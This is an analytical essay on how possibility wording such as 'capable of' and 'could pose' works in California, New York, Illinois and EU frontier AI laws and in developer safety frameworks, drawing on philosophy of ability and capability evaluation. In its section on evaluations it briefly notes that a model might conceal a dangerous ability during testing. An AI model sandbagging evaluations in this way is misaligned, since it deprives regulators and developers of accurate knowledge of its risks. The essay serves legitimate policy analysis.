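# "Could", "capable of" and "high-impact": possibility wording in frontier AI laws and developer safety frameworks

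## The phrases and the duties that depend on them

Laws on the most advanced AI models, and the safety policies that AI companies write for themselves, often base duties on what a model could do. A developer may have to test a model, publish a report on it or hold it back because the model is "capable of" some harm or its capabilities "could pose" a risk, even though no harm has occurred. These modal phrases, which describe what can, could, may or will happen, appear in bills and statutes from California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, and in the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

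A language model that has harmed nobody might refuse every request for help with a biological weapon in ordinary use. Testers might then retrain it until it stops refusing and gives working help to a person with no laboratory experience. Two engineers at the company could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the model is "capable of" causing mass casualties. One might say no, because nobody who uses the product as sold can get the help. The other might say yes, because the model has the knowledge and only its training to refuse keeps users from getting it. They disagree about which situations the word "capable" covers, and a developer whose duties depend on that word needs to know which of them is right.

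Lawsuits usually start from conduct or injury. For example, the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced a suit against OpenAI, alleges that the company developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. Duties that depend on phrases such as "could" or "capable of" apply earlier, when the only evidence may be test results and an argument about what they imply.

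### Models, thresholds and tests

The American state laws build on the term "foundation model", which means a model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. The models behind the well-known chatbots are foundation models. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model whose training has taken more than 10^26 operations. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. The count includes later fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on additional data.

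A figure like 10^26 is a compute threshold, an amount of calculation above which a rule applies. Engineers commonly estimate training compute as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters would thus cross the line after about 33 trillion tokens. Only a handful of models had done so by mid-2026, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, which cites projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

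Compute is only a proxy for danger. To find out whether a model can help someone cause harm, such as by making a pathogen, developers run capability evaluations. The model attempts relevant tasks, such as troubleshooting a laboratory protocol or breaking into a practice network, and graders score the results. Success shows that the model can do the task, at least under the conditions of the test. Failure is harder to interpret, because the same model might have succeeded with a better prompt, more attempts or access to a search engine. Elicitation is the prompting, tools or training that testers use to bring out what a model can do, and a test with poor elicitation will understate the model's abilities. A model might also conceal a dangerous ability during the test, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists among the difficulties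 peculiar to the field.

Safeguards, by contrast, can make a capable model look harmless. They are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and access limits that keep people from misusing a model. Testers can leave them on or remove them. The model in the example would pass a safety test with its safeguards on and fail with them off, and both results would be correct.

### The texts and their status

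| Text | Modal phrase | Status in December 2026 | Duty it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm" | Never became law; governor's veto on September 29, 2024 | Assessing a model before use or release |
| California SB 53 | "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk" | In force since January 1, 2026 | Publishing, and complying with, a framework that describes thresholds for such capabilities |
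| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same phrase as SB 53 | Enacted; in force from January 1, 2027 | Same as SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same phrase as SB 53 | Enacted; in force from January 1, 2027, framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 | Same as SB 53, with a yearly outside audit |
| EU AI Act | "high impact capabilities" | In force; duties on general-purpose models apply since August 2025 | Classification of a model as one "with systemic risk", which brings extra duties |
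| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks | Capability thresholds in each company's own words, many of them about uplift | Company policies, open to revision; SB 53 gives published frameworks legal force | Which safeguards a model needs, and whether development or release goes ahead |

In the last row, "uplift" means how much more likely a person is to complete a task with the model than with a stated set of other tools and help.

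SB 1047 was the most demanding of the American texts. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and the law firm Foley & Lardner reported that he raised concerns about which models it covered. California's replacement, SB 53, has been in force since the start of 2026, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). New York's RAISE Act was first signed on December 19, 2025, and an amendment on March 27, 2026 brought it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). After the amendment, the two states require identical frameworks and define catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

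Illinois passed the third state law, SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The engrossed version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contains the "could pose" phrase word for word. The disclosure and whistleblower duties begin in January 2027 and the framework and audit duties a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). For most of 2026, California's was the only one of the three state laws in operation.

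No federal measure has displaced any of them so far. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described the states on December 2 as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. The attempts have been executive actions rather than statutes. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), an executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain broadband funds. The White House released a legislative framework in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override state AI laws that conflict with it. The Justice Department has since placed the task force's work under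 a new Super Intelligence Task Force, whose effect remains to be seen, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in Congress on July 23, 2026, could matter more. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas, which cover most of what the state frontier laws require: what developers disclose about risks, how outside auditors check them and how they report incidents. But Trahan is rewriting the bill. Her November 19 outline, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), would let states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one, but she had not released the full text by the end of November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame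 and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author, in a Congress where Democrats will hold both chambers from January. If such a version passed, someone would have to decide whether SB 53 is more protective than the federal act, and the answer could depend partly on how many models each act's risk wording covers.

### Coverage and content

In these laws and frameworks, a modal phrase such as "capable of" or "could pose" can set the test for which developers are covered, so that a developer has no duties until its model meets that test. It can also help define what a developer that is already covered must assess, publish or refrain from doing. Much confusion about "capable of" and "could pose" comes from mistaking the second use for the first.

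SB 53 uses numerical thresholds to determine which companies it covers. A company that has trained a frontier model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, it is a large frontier developer and must publish a framework. Suppose two companies each train the same model with 2 × 10^26 operations, one with revenue of $400 million and the other with $600 million. Only the second must publish a framework, though both must publish a basic transparency report when they release the model. If a third company trains a far more dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, it has used too little compute for the model to count as a frontier model, so the words "could pose a catastrophic risk" don't apply to it.

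The third company would be treated differently in Europe. Article 51 of the AI Act, in the text at ai-act-law.eu, classifies a general-purpose model as one with systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", so this phrase determines which models are covered. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can also decide to classify a model this way if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, so a model below the threshold can still be covered.

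The review criteria in SB 53 help explain why a legislature would prefer a number. The law directs California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A count of operations does well on all three criteria, while "capable of causing a catastrophe" does badly because nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. But a number can miss the risk the law is about, and the legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. Another option is to let an official decide. According to Mondaq, a Trump administration executive order on a voluntary regime for frontier models contains no compute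 figure and leaves the determination to the director of the National Security Agency.

Even after the numerical criteria have determined coverage, the phrase still affects a developer's duties, but indirectly. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for identifying capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies mitigations based on the results. It does not forbid the release of a model with such capabilities. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures. But the developer must comply with what it publishes, so its own wording defines its legal duty. Penalties are up to $1 million per violation in California and, from 2027, up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

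That gives the companies' frameworks a weight they did not have as purely voluntary documents, and it makes vagueness in them more harmful to the public. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the organisation SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept, often because its thresholds used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Some revisions had also weakened earlier commitments. The benchmark is strict for such a young field, and the scores date from 2025, before this year's revisions. Still, a regulator who wants to show that a company broke its own framework needs a specific commitment to point to, and the study found few of them.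 It also notes that what would count as a violation under SB 53 remains legally unclear.

SB 1047 went further than its successor, and it divided the content of the duty between two wordings. Before releasing a covered model, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the developer had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The bar on release used other language: it applied if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model "will" do so. A developer could have found its model reasonably capable, put strong safeguards around it and released it lawfully. Coverage, again, came from compute and from a training cost above $100 million. (Newsom's concern about which models the bill covered was therefore a concern about the numbers. Rewording "reasonably capable" would not have met it.)

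A modal phrase can also set the condition for using a government power. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports a proposed federal bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it deems capable of causing "catastrophic harm". Under such a law, a dispute over "capable" would be about whether a company may keep its system running, whereas under SB 53 it is primarily about what the company has to write down.

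### Four questions about any such phrase

Whatever its function, each phrase has broad readings, which more models satisfy, and strict readings, which fewer models satisfy. Choosing between them requires knowing four things.

The phrase's meaning also depends on which circumstances count, such as ordinary use, use by an expert at prompting, use after retraining, or use with the safeguards removed. The two engineers disagreed only about this. Drafters can at least raise the question, as they did in SB 1047. The bill defined "post-training modification" to include fine-tuning a model, giving it tools or data, removing its safeguards and combining it with other software, and it required developers to describe how their tests dealt with such changes.

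Modal force is the strength of a claim about what a model can do, which ranges from "in at least one case" through "probably" to "in every case". Suppose the retrained model gives usable help in one conversation out of two hundred. It can help, in the sense that it sometimes does, but it would be odd to call it a reliable assistant. An adverb like "reasonably" may or may not make the claim stronger.

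How much a model helps a novice depends on the baseline, meaning the tools and help the person is assumed to have without the model. A model that repeats a textbook may add little. SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes risk from information that the public can already get, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model. SB 1047 had a related exclusion for information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model. Its baseline could therefore include another company's smaller chatbot, while SB 53's can't include any foundation model. Output that matches what the smaller chatbot provides might count under SB 53 but be excluded under SB 1047.

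Finally, the laws differ in whose evidence they rely on. Under SB 53 the developer sets the thresholds and runs the assessments. In Illinois an outside auditor will check each year whether the developer has complied, and in the EU the Commission can reach its own decision about a model. These arrangements matter most when the evidence is thin. If the testers in the example had never removed the safeguards, they would have had no dangerous result to report, even though the model would have been the same. Whether the developer could then treat the model as incapable depends on whether the phrase refers to what the model can do or to what anyone has found out about it.

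## How "can", "could" and "capable of" get their meaning

Most linguists and philosophers who debate what "can" means start from an account that goes back to Angelika Kratzer and David Lewis. In *What 'must' and 'can' must and can mean*, Kratzer (1977) defined both words relative to the facts the speaker has in view. Something must be so if it follows logically from those facts, and it can be so if it is compatible with them. Lewis held a similar view of abilities. As Garrett (2026) states his theory in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, a person can do something relative to certain facts if and only if doing it is compatible with those facts.

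"Can" means that something holds in at least one of a set of circumstances, while "must" means that it holds in all of them. Context determines which set, and the two engineers who disagreed about "capable" had different sets in mind. An English speaker who has never studied Finnish can speak it in the sense that an ape can't, because she has the larynx and nervous system for it. But if a colleague needs a Finnish interpreter this afternoon, she can't speak it, because the relevant circumstances are now those in which she has had no lessons.

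Kratzer argued that words like "can" have a single, incomplete meaning that context completes, rather than several unrelated meanings, as "bank" does (Menéndez-Benito 2007, MIT linguistics course). A judge who looks up "capable" in a dictionary will therefore find its meaning but not the information that completes it.

Garrett thinks Lewis's version is too permissive. Speaking Finnish is logically compatible with Donald Trump's being president, but nobody can speak Finnish "relative to" that fact, so the facts have to be relevant ones. He also relays an objection from the philosopher James Van Cleve. A man menaced by a crocodile can escape relative to some facts but not others, and if no set of facts is better than another, there is no answer to whether he can escape. In conversation this is manageable because people can ask each other what they mean. A statute has to give one answer for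 each model, so if the legislature doesn't choose the facts, someone else will have to.

When we judge what someone or something can do, we should set aside at least the facts about what people will actually do. Garrett points out that if nobody will kill the president next year, it doesn't follow that nobody can. Similarly, a model may be able to help with a weapon even if its developer is right that no customer will ever ask it to.

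Lewis himself was dissatisfied with the simple account. In notes found after his death, he proposed that someone is able to do something when there is no obstacle, where an obstacle is something that would still prevent the act if things were slightly different. Garrett objects that this leaves out impossibilities, such as sitting and standing at once. But the idea suits AI safeguards rather well. Refusal training would not be an obstacle in Lewis's sense if it fails when a user rewords the request, but it might be one if it withstands months of expert attempts to get around it.

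### Facts and evidence

Circumstantial possibility concerns what could happen given the facts about a thing and its surroundings. A car that can reach 200 kilometres an hour has the engine for it, whether or not anybody has ever found out. Epistemic possibility concerns what the evidence does not rule out. In *Epistemic Modals in Context* (2005), a television reporter says that a missing celebrity, Professor Granger, "might be in Prague", because she had planned a trip there and nobody around him knows whether she went. His claim depends on the information he has. If Granger stayed at home and he learned this from a phone call, he would be wrong to keep saying she might be in Prague, though nothing about her would have changed.

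The same sentence can often express either kind of possibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example "The coin might come up heads". In the epistemic sense, this can be true even if the speaker knows the coin is weighted, as long as she doesn't know which way. If it is weighted so heavily that it always lands tails, heads is still possible for all she knows, even though it is impossible given how the coin is weighted.

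An untested model is like the weighted coin. Its developer can truthfully say that the model could be dangerous, meaning that nobody has ruled it out. Good tests might make that statement false without changing the model. The developer can change what the model could do in the circumstantial sense only by changing the model or its surroundings. So a duty that depends on epistemic possibility gives developers a reason to test if they expect the results to rule out danger. A duty that depends on circumstantial possibility applies regardless of what anyone knows about the model, though ignorance makes a breach harder to prove.

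### When a model can do something

Philosophers have only recently applied this work to AI. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin first separate the model from its surroundings. They identify a language model with its architecture and parameters, which together compute a score for each possible next token. They call everything else the background conditions: the wording of the prompt, the procedure for choosing a token from the scores, hidden instructions from the developer, and filters on inputs and outputs. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention, but it has legal consequences because companies usually sell the whole system, including the filters.

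They then set out what they call the orthodox analysis, which they believe most machine learning practitioners hold:

M is able to do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which M reliably does X.

This account adds a reliability requirement to Kratzer and Lewis's "at least one circumstance". It explains why one failed test is weak evidence that an ability is missing. Harding and Sharadin's running example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He still has this ability when someone dims the lights. Similarly, a model that can do arithmetic may fail a test because the question was badly worded.

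The need for reliability is clearest from UNIFORM, a model they invented to illustrate it. UNIFORM ignores its input and picks each token at random, with equal probability. Every sequence of tokens has some chance of coming up, so on some possible occasion UNIFORM prints a correct proof or a working recipe for a nerve agent. If one possible success were enough, UNIFORM would be able to do anything a language model can do. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the probability that it prints any particular 200-token text is 1 in 50,000^200, or about 10^-940.

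Harding and Sharadin don't set a figure for how reliable a model must be. They remark in a footnote that for some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, people may be concerned if there is any situation in which the model does it, so the threshold depends on the capability. This seems right, and it matters more for weapons than for hate speech. A success rate of one in a hundred would be far too low for a translator, but a model that gives a working attack plan at that rate is a serious problem. The remark can't mean that any success at all is enough, because UNIFORM would then count as dangerous again.

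### What it is for a model to "try"

A model can also succeed reliably for the wrong reason. Harding and Sharadin describe a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever he asks, then asks for 23 + 34. The model correctly replies 57. In a variant, the user tells it to output a random number between 50 and 60, and it happens to reply 57. Neither reply is evidence that the model can add. A similar problem has occurred in real evaluations. A 2019 study they cite found that the language model BERT owed much of its high score on a logical inference test to crude rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell on questions the researchers wrote so that those rules would give the wrong answer.

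To exclude such cases, Harding and Sharadin adapt an old idea about human abilities, that a person who would do something if she tried is able to do it. On their conditional analysis, a model M is able to do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, M reliably succeeds at X whenever it "tries" to. By "tries" they mean that the best explanation of the model's output is that the output is directed at doing X, and they don't claim that a model has a will.

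For a language model, Harding and Sharadin turn this into a test with two parts. The output should change when a tester changes the input in a way that matters to the task, and it should stay the same when the change doesn't matter. Suppose a model without any odd instructions answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" Replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. The model told to say 57 fails the first part, because it will still say 57 when the sum is 58. The model told to pick a random number fails the second, because its answer is likely to change when the tester writes "plus" instead of the plus sign. An evaluator would discard both replies as non-attempts and measure reliability on the remaining attempts. If very few remain, Harding and Sharadin advise caution about the result.

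The distinction helps with the engineers' dispute over a model that refuses to help with a biological weapon. A model that refuses has not attempted the task, so its refusal is not a failed attempt. Harding and Sharadin argue that refusal training mostly changes how often a model tries to do something harmful, rather than what happens when it tries. They argue similarly that if a filter blocked every harmful output, the model would still have the ability, but the system of model and filter would not. The engineer who said "capable" was therefore right about the model, and the other was right about the product.

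The testers in that example got their result by retraining the model. Harding and Sharadin regard a retrained model as a different model, so its success is only indirect evidence about the original. They suggest that the amount of computation used in retraining could measure how hard the ability was to bring out. The original probably had the ability already if a few hours of retraining are enough, but probably didn't if the testers had to teach it virology. A legislature can avoid the problem by writing the law so that it also covers what a model could do after retraining.

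The word "trying" causes difficulties, several of which Harding and Sharadin raise themselves. Their test has no second part for some tasks, such as translation, where almost any change to the input matters. Behaviour alone may also fail to show which explanation of an output is best, in which case researchers would have to look at the computations inside the model. If refusal training worked perfectly, no prompt would ever get a model to attempt hate speech. Most people would then say that the training had removed the ability, even though it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried.

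Harding and Sharadin take their remedy for this last case from the philosophers Matthew Mandelkern, Ginger Schultheis and David Boylan, who studied human abilities. A person who is too nervous to dance when she tries to may still be able to dance, if there is something else she could try that would generally result in her dancing. The revised analysis therefore requires that some action be practically available to the agent that would result in her doing X if she tried it. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin propose measuring availability by the probability that the model produces an output that counts as the action. A model perfectly trained to refuse has no appreciable probability of producing such an output, so it lacks the ability. The drawback is that refusal training, which seemed to leave abilities intact, now removes them if it is good enough.

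I doubt that trying should matter much in laws about catastrophes. A model that recites a memorised laboratory protocol may not meet Harding and Sharadin's condition, but the protocol works just as well for the person who reads it. They accept that, in one sense, a model that has just done something must have been capable of it, and that this circumstantial sense might matter in deciding where to deploy a model. Their condition is more useful for prediction, because an evaluator who knows that a model succeeds only on questions it has memorised can expect it to fail on new ones. That is a good reason to consider trying when testing a model, but it doesn't justify writing trying into a statute.

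### What a person can do with a model

Most of the feared harms need a human being as well as a model. Harding and Sharadin set aside a separate schema for these cases and leave its analysis to another paper:

U is able to do X using M.

In their example, a model may be unable to create malware while inexperienced programmers can create it using the model. This can happen because people and models can divide the work. A model might never produce a complete working program because it loses track of long projects, but still be able to explain an error message, write one function at a time and tell a novice which ideas will fail. If the novice keeps track of the project and runs the code, the two can produce a working program that neither could have made alone.

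Conversely, a model may be able to design a harmful program even though a particular novice can't get one from it, perhaps because a filter stops him or because he can't tell a good answer from a plausible bad one. Neither claim implies the other, so they need separate tests. A developer that gives its model tasks to complete alone is testing M. To test U, it needs human participants, and it must decide who they are, how long they get and what other tools they may use. SB 1047's phrase "causing or materially enabling" covers both kinds of claim, and "enabling" fits the user schema most naturally.

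### A general template

With probability in place of "reliably", most of these claims fit one form:

There is a circumstance c in the set C such that P(harm given M and c) ≥ t.

M is the model, C is the set of circumstances that count, and t is the lowest probability of harm that satisfies the phrase. A circumstance can include a user with a certain skill and budget, so the template also covers the user schema. A reading is broader when C is larger or t is lower, because either change can only make the claim easier to satisfy. The two engineers agreed on M and on every probability, but only one included circumstances without safeguards in C.

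"Capable of causing a critical harm" identifies the model and the harm but gives no value for C or t, and neither does "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". Neither phrase specifies whether the user is a novice or a state laboratory, whether the safeguards are on, or whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough. "High impact capabilities" is vaguer still because it doesn't identify the harm. Definitions elsewhere in a statute can supply some of the missing details, and much of the argument over these texts is about how much those definitions supply.

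C and t also depend on each other, because someone has to decide what counts as one circumstance. Take the retrained model that gives usable help in one conversation out of two hundred. If c is a single conversation, the probability is 0.5 percent. If c is a user who holds two hundred such conversations, and each is independent of the others, the probability of at least one usable answer is

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63 percent.

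The model is the same in both calculations, so setting t achieves little unless the regulator also specifies how many attempts a user gets. The higher figure is the chance of receiving the answer, and a novice may not recognise it among the other 199 responses.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper for a leading machine learning conference, argue that anyone who treats a test score as evidence of capability has already assumed a theory of what capability is. They argue that a model's errors are often systematic, because its results shift with the phrasing of the question, the settings for choosing tokens and the surrounding conversation. Their equation for an observed result adds a term for each of these influences to the model's underlying ability on the question. Nearly all evaluations of AI models report averages, which would make sense if the errors were random noise around the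 model's true ability.

An average is also the wrong quantity for the template, which requires only one suitable circumstance. Suppose testers try ten prompts, and the model gives dangerous help 90 percent of the time with one of them and never with the other nine. Its average is 9 percent. If t is one half, the model is capable under the template, even though its average is well below t. A model can therefore appear to cross a threshold or not depending on whether a safety report gives the average or the highest rate.

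The template expresses circumstantial possibility. Adding "the evidence does not rule out that" before it gives an epistemic reading, which makes the claim depend on the quality of the tests as well as on C and t. The template also omits the baseline that developers' definitions of uplift include.

### One user in particular, or someone or other

A sentence with "some" and "could" can mean two things even after C and t are fixed, depending on scope, the logical order of its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example "A man dies in a car accident every 5 minutes". Everybody takes "every 5 minutes" to have wide scope, so that it governs "a man" and there is a new victim each time. If "a man" had wide scope, the sentence would mean that the same man dies every 5 minutes.

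The same thing happens with words like "must". In *Inexact Ability*, Loets borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker: "President Carter must appoint a woman to the court." This can be true even if there is no particular woman whom Carter must appoint. Philosophers call this the de dicto reading, because the requirement is only that the appointee fit the description "a woman". On the de re reading, there is a particular woman whom Carter must appoint.

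"Some user could cause harm with this model" has the same two readings. Read de re, it means that a particular user, such as a malicious virologist with an account, could cause harm with the model. Read de dicto, it means that it is possible that someone or other causes harm with it. A developer that had vetted all its present customers might have good grounds to deny the de re claim, but would find the de dicto claim harder to deny, because new customers sign up every day and someone may steal the model.

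If the group of users were fixed, the two readings would be equivalent under the "at least one circumstance" account. In any circumstance where someone in the group causes harm, a particular member causes it, so that member is a user who could. Loets makes this point about abilities in general. A probability threshold makes the readings differ again. Suppose a model has a million users, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe with it. The chance that at least one of them does is about 63 percent. If t is one half, the de dicto claim is true, but the de re claim isn't true of any user.

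This affects what kind of evidence a developer needs. A trial with forty novices can show how much the model helps a typical novice, but it says little about the chance that one person among millions succeeds. (The wording of the state laws and of the EU AI Act raises its own questions of scope.)

### The darts player

The best-known objection to the simple account is a 1976 argument by the philosopher Anthony Kenny, which Loets reconstructs. A novice at darts says that she can hit the board, but that she can't hit the top of it and can't hit the bottom, because her aim isn't good enough. All of this sounds true, but it can't all be true if "can" means "in at least one circumstance". Any circumstance in which her dart hits the board is one in which it hits the top or the bottom, so she can do at least one of the two things she says she can't. Kenny concluded that ability does not follow the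 ordinary logic of possibility. If he was right, Kratzer and Lewis's account fails for the sense of "can" that matters most in "capable of".

Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan also needed an answer, because on Loets's reading their own analysis of ability has the same problem. They start by observing that most claims about ability are general. "Morty can swim" isn't about a particular time or place. Likewise, when the novice says she can hit the board, she means that she generally can. On some throws she can hit the top and on others the bottom, so she can't generally do either. Loets compares this to "Morty meets a friend on Sundays", which may be true even if he doesn't meet the same friend every week.

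Loets calls this proposal elegant but doubts that it is a complete explanation. The novice could just as sensibly say that she is able to hit the board right now, but not a particular area of it, and "right now" leaves nothing to generalise over. Loets's own solution is that people often hear "able to" as "able to intentionally". The novice can hit the board intentionally, but she can't intentionally hit the top. Loets limits this solution to agents and their actions, however, because a theory can also be "able to" explain the data, and theories have no intentions. Harding and Sharadin refer to language models as non-agents, though they say that their argument doesn't depend on the label. If the label is right, Loets's solution does not apply to models. Loets thinks generality may play a larger role for things that are not agents.

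For models, a probability threshold handles the case without any appeal to intentions. If the novice hits the board with 80 percent of her throws, half of them in the top and half in the bottom, then with t at one half she can hit the board (80 percent) but not the top or the bottom (40 percent each), as she says. Kenny's argument works only against a reading on which a bare possibility is enough, which UNIFORM had already given a reason to reject. Harding and Sharadin's "reliably" has the same effect as the threshold. No single value of t will suit every task, though, since a good striker can score from outside the penalty area even if most of her attempts from there fail.

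A developer that divides a danger into parts and assesses each one separately can miss a capability. Suppose there are three ways to break into a certain network, and on any one attempt a model has a 20 percent chance of succeeding by each, but never succeeds by two at once. Its overall chance of breaking in is 60 percent. If "can" requires at least a 50 percent chance of success, the model can break into the network, but a developer that applies the same threshold to each method separately would find that it can't do so by any of them.

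## "Reasonably capable of causing": which circumstances count in California's SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), on February 7, 2024. The word "capable" usually leaves open which circumstances count, but the original bill specified them. Its central term was "hazardous capability". A model had one if people could use it to enable mass casualties from a biological weapon, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or another harm of that order, in a way that would be significantly harder without such a model. The capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model to demonstrate it, including by removing its safeguards.

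This definition would have settled the two engineers' disagreement about the retrained model. C, the set of circumstances that count, included retraining and missing safeguards, so the model had a hazardous capability even if no customer could ever reach it. But the drafters put no limit on how much retraining the experts could do. The definition would arguably have covered even a model that the experts had taught virology from scratch, although "demonstrate" suggests bringing out an ability that the model already has.

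The definition mattered because a developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by ruling out such a capability. Before training a model, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which required it to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. This added an epistemic test, about what the developer knew, to the circumstantial test of what the model could do. A developer that saw a 90 percent chance that its next model would be harmless would have expected no hazardous capability, but it could hardly have excluded the possibility of one, so the duties would have applied.

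The April 16 amendments to the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) did not change the definition, but they made the determination optional and renamed it a "limited duty exemption". By early June, the bill required a developer to give "reasonable assurance" that the capability was absent, and defined "reasonable assurance" as less than full or practical certainty.

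The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then removed both the exemption and the term "hazardous capability". Its analysis for a June 18 hearing, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), gives two reasons for removing the exemption. Developers had to judge a model that did not exist yet, and the bill assumed that models above a certain amount of compute were inherently risky, so exempting some of them entirely made little sense. The committee dropped "hazardous capability" to simplify the language of the bill, which had alternated between that term and "critical harm", its name for the listed harms.

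The committee removed the sentence about expert fine-tuning along with the term, and added a duty to assess, before a model's use or release, whether it was "reasonably capable of causing a critical harm". The committee's analysis does not explain the word "reasonably" or discuss the removal of the fine-tuning sentence, which had been the bill's clearest statement about which circumstances count.

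### Ability and risk

Each version also barred developers from using or releasing some models, and the wording of the bar changed along with the wording on capability.

| Version | What the developer had to work out | When it could not release the model |
|---|---|---|
| Before June 18 | Whether it could rule out a hazardous capability | Unreasonable risk that an individual "may be able to use" such a capability to cause a critical harm |
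| Amendments of June 18 | Whether the model was "reasonably capable of causing" a critical harm | Unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative "can" cause or enable one |
| Final text, late August | Whether the model was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling" a critical harm | Unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative "will" cause or materially enable one |

The assessment concerned what a model was able to do, while the ban on release depended on the risk that it would cause or enable harm. Suppose a model can give a novice effective help with a pathogen when its safeguards are removed. Its developer keeps the model on its own servers, filters the output, monitors accounts and sells access only to laboratories it has vetted. The model is still capable of enabling a mass-casualty attack, but the chance that it will do so may be very small. In that case, the developer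 could have answered "yes" to the assessment and lawfully released the model.

The worse the harm, the smaller its chance must be for the risk to be reasonable. A one-in-100,000 annual chance of a million deaths has the same expected toll as ten certain deaths a year, and a jury might well call that risk unreasonable.

The change from "can" to "will" let safeguards count. If testers have already shown that a model can enable a critical harm, the "risk that it can" is a certainty, so under the old wording a strict attorney general could have argued that no filter would make release lawful. The legislature made the change sometime in the summer. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amended versions from that period dated June 20, July 3, August 19 and August 22. The June committee had already fixed another weakness in the ban on release. The bill originally required developers to "refrain"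 from releasing a model that was too risky, and the committee, citing Merriam-Webster, worried that this required them only to try their best not to.

In the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as passed by both houses, a "yes" to the assessment had little direct effect. Whatever the assessment found, the developer had to keep its test records, take reasonable care to put safeguards in place, try to make the model's actions traceable and report the outcome to the attorney general. If a company answered "yes" and then did little about it, that would have been strong evidence of carelessness. An earlier version had freed developers from most of the bill if they ruled out a "hazardous capability", but the final text had no equivalent exemption for models found not to be "reasonably capable".

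### Three readings of "reasonably"

"Reasonably" could limit which circumstances count. A model would then be reasonably capable if it could cause the harm in situations a developer should expect, such as persistent attempts by a clever novice, but perhaps not if it needed a year of retraining in a state laboratory. The word could also raise the degree of ability required, as in "reasonably good at chess", which means a higher t in the template. Or it could describe the assessor's judgement, so that a model is reasonably capable if a sensible person would conclude from the available evidence that it is capable.

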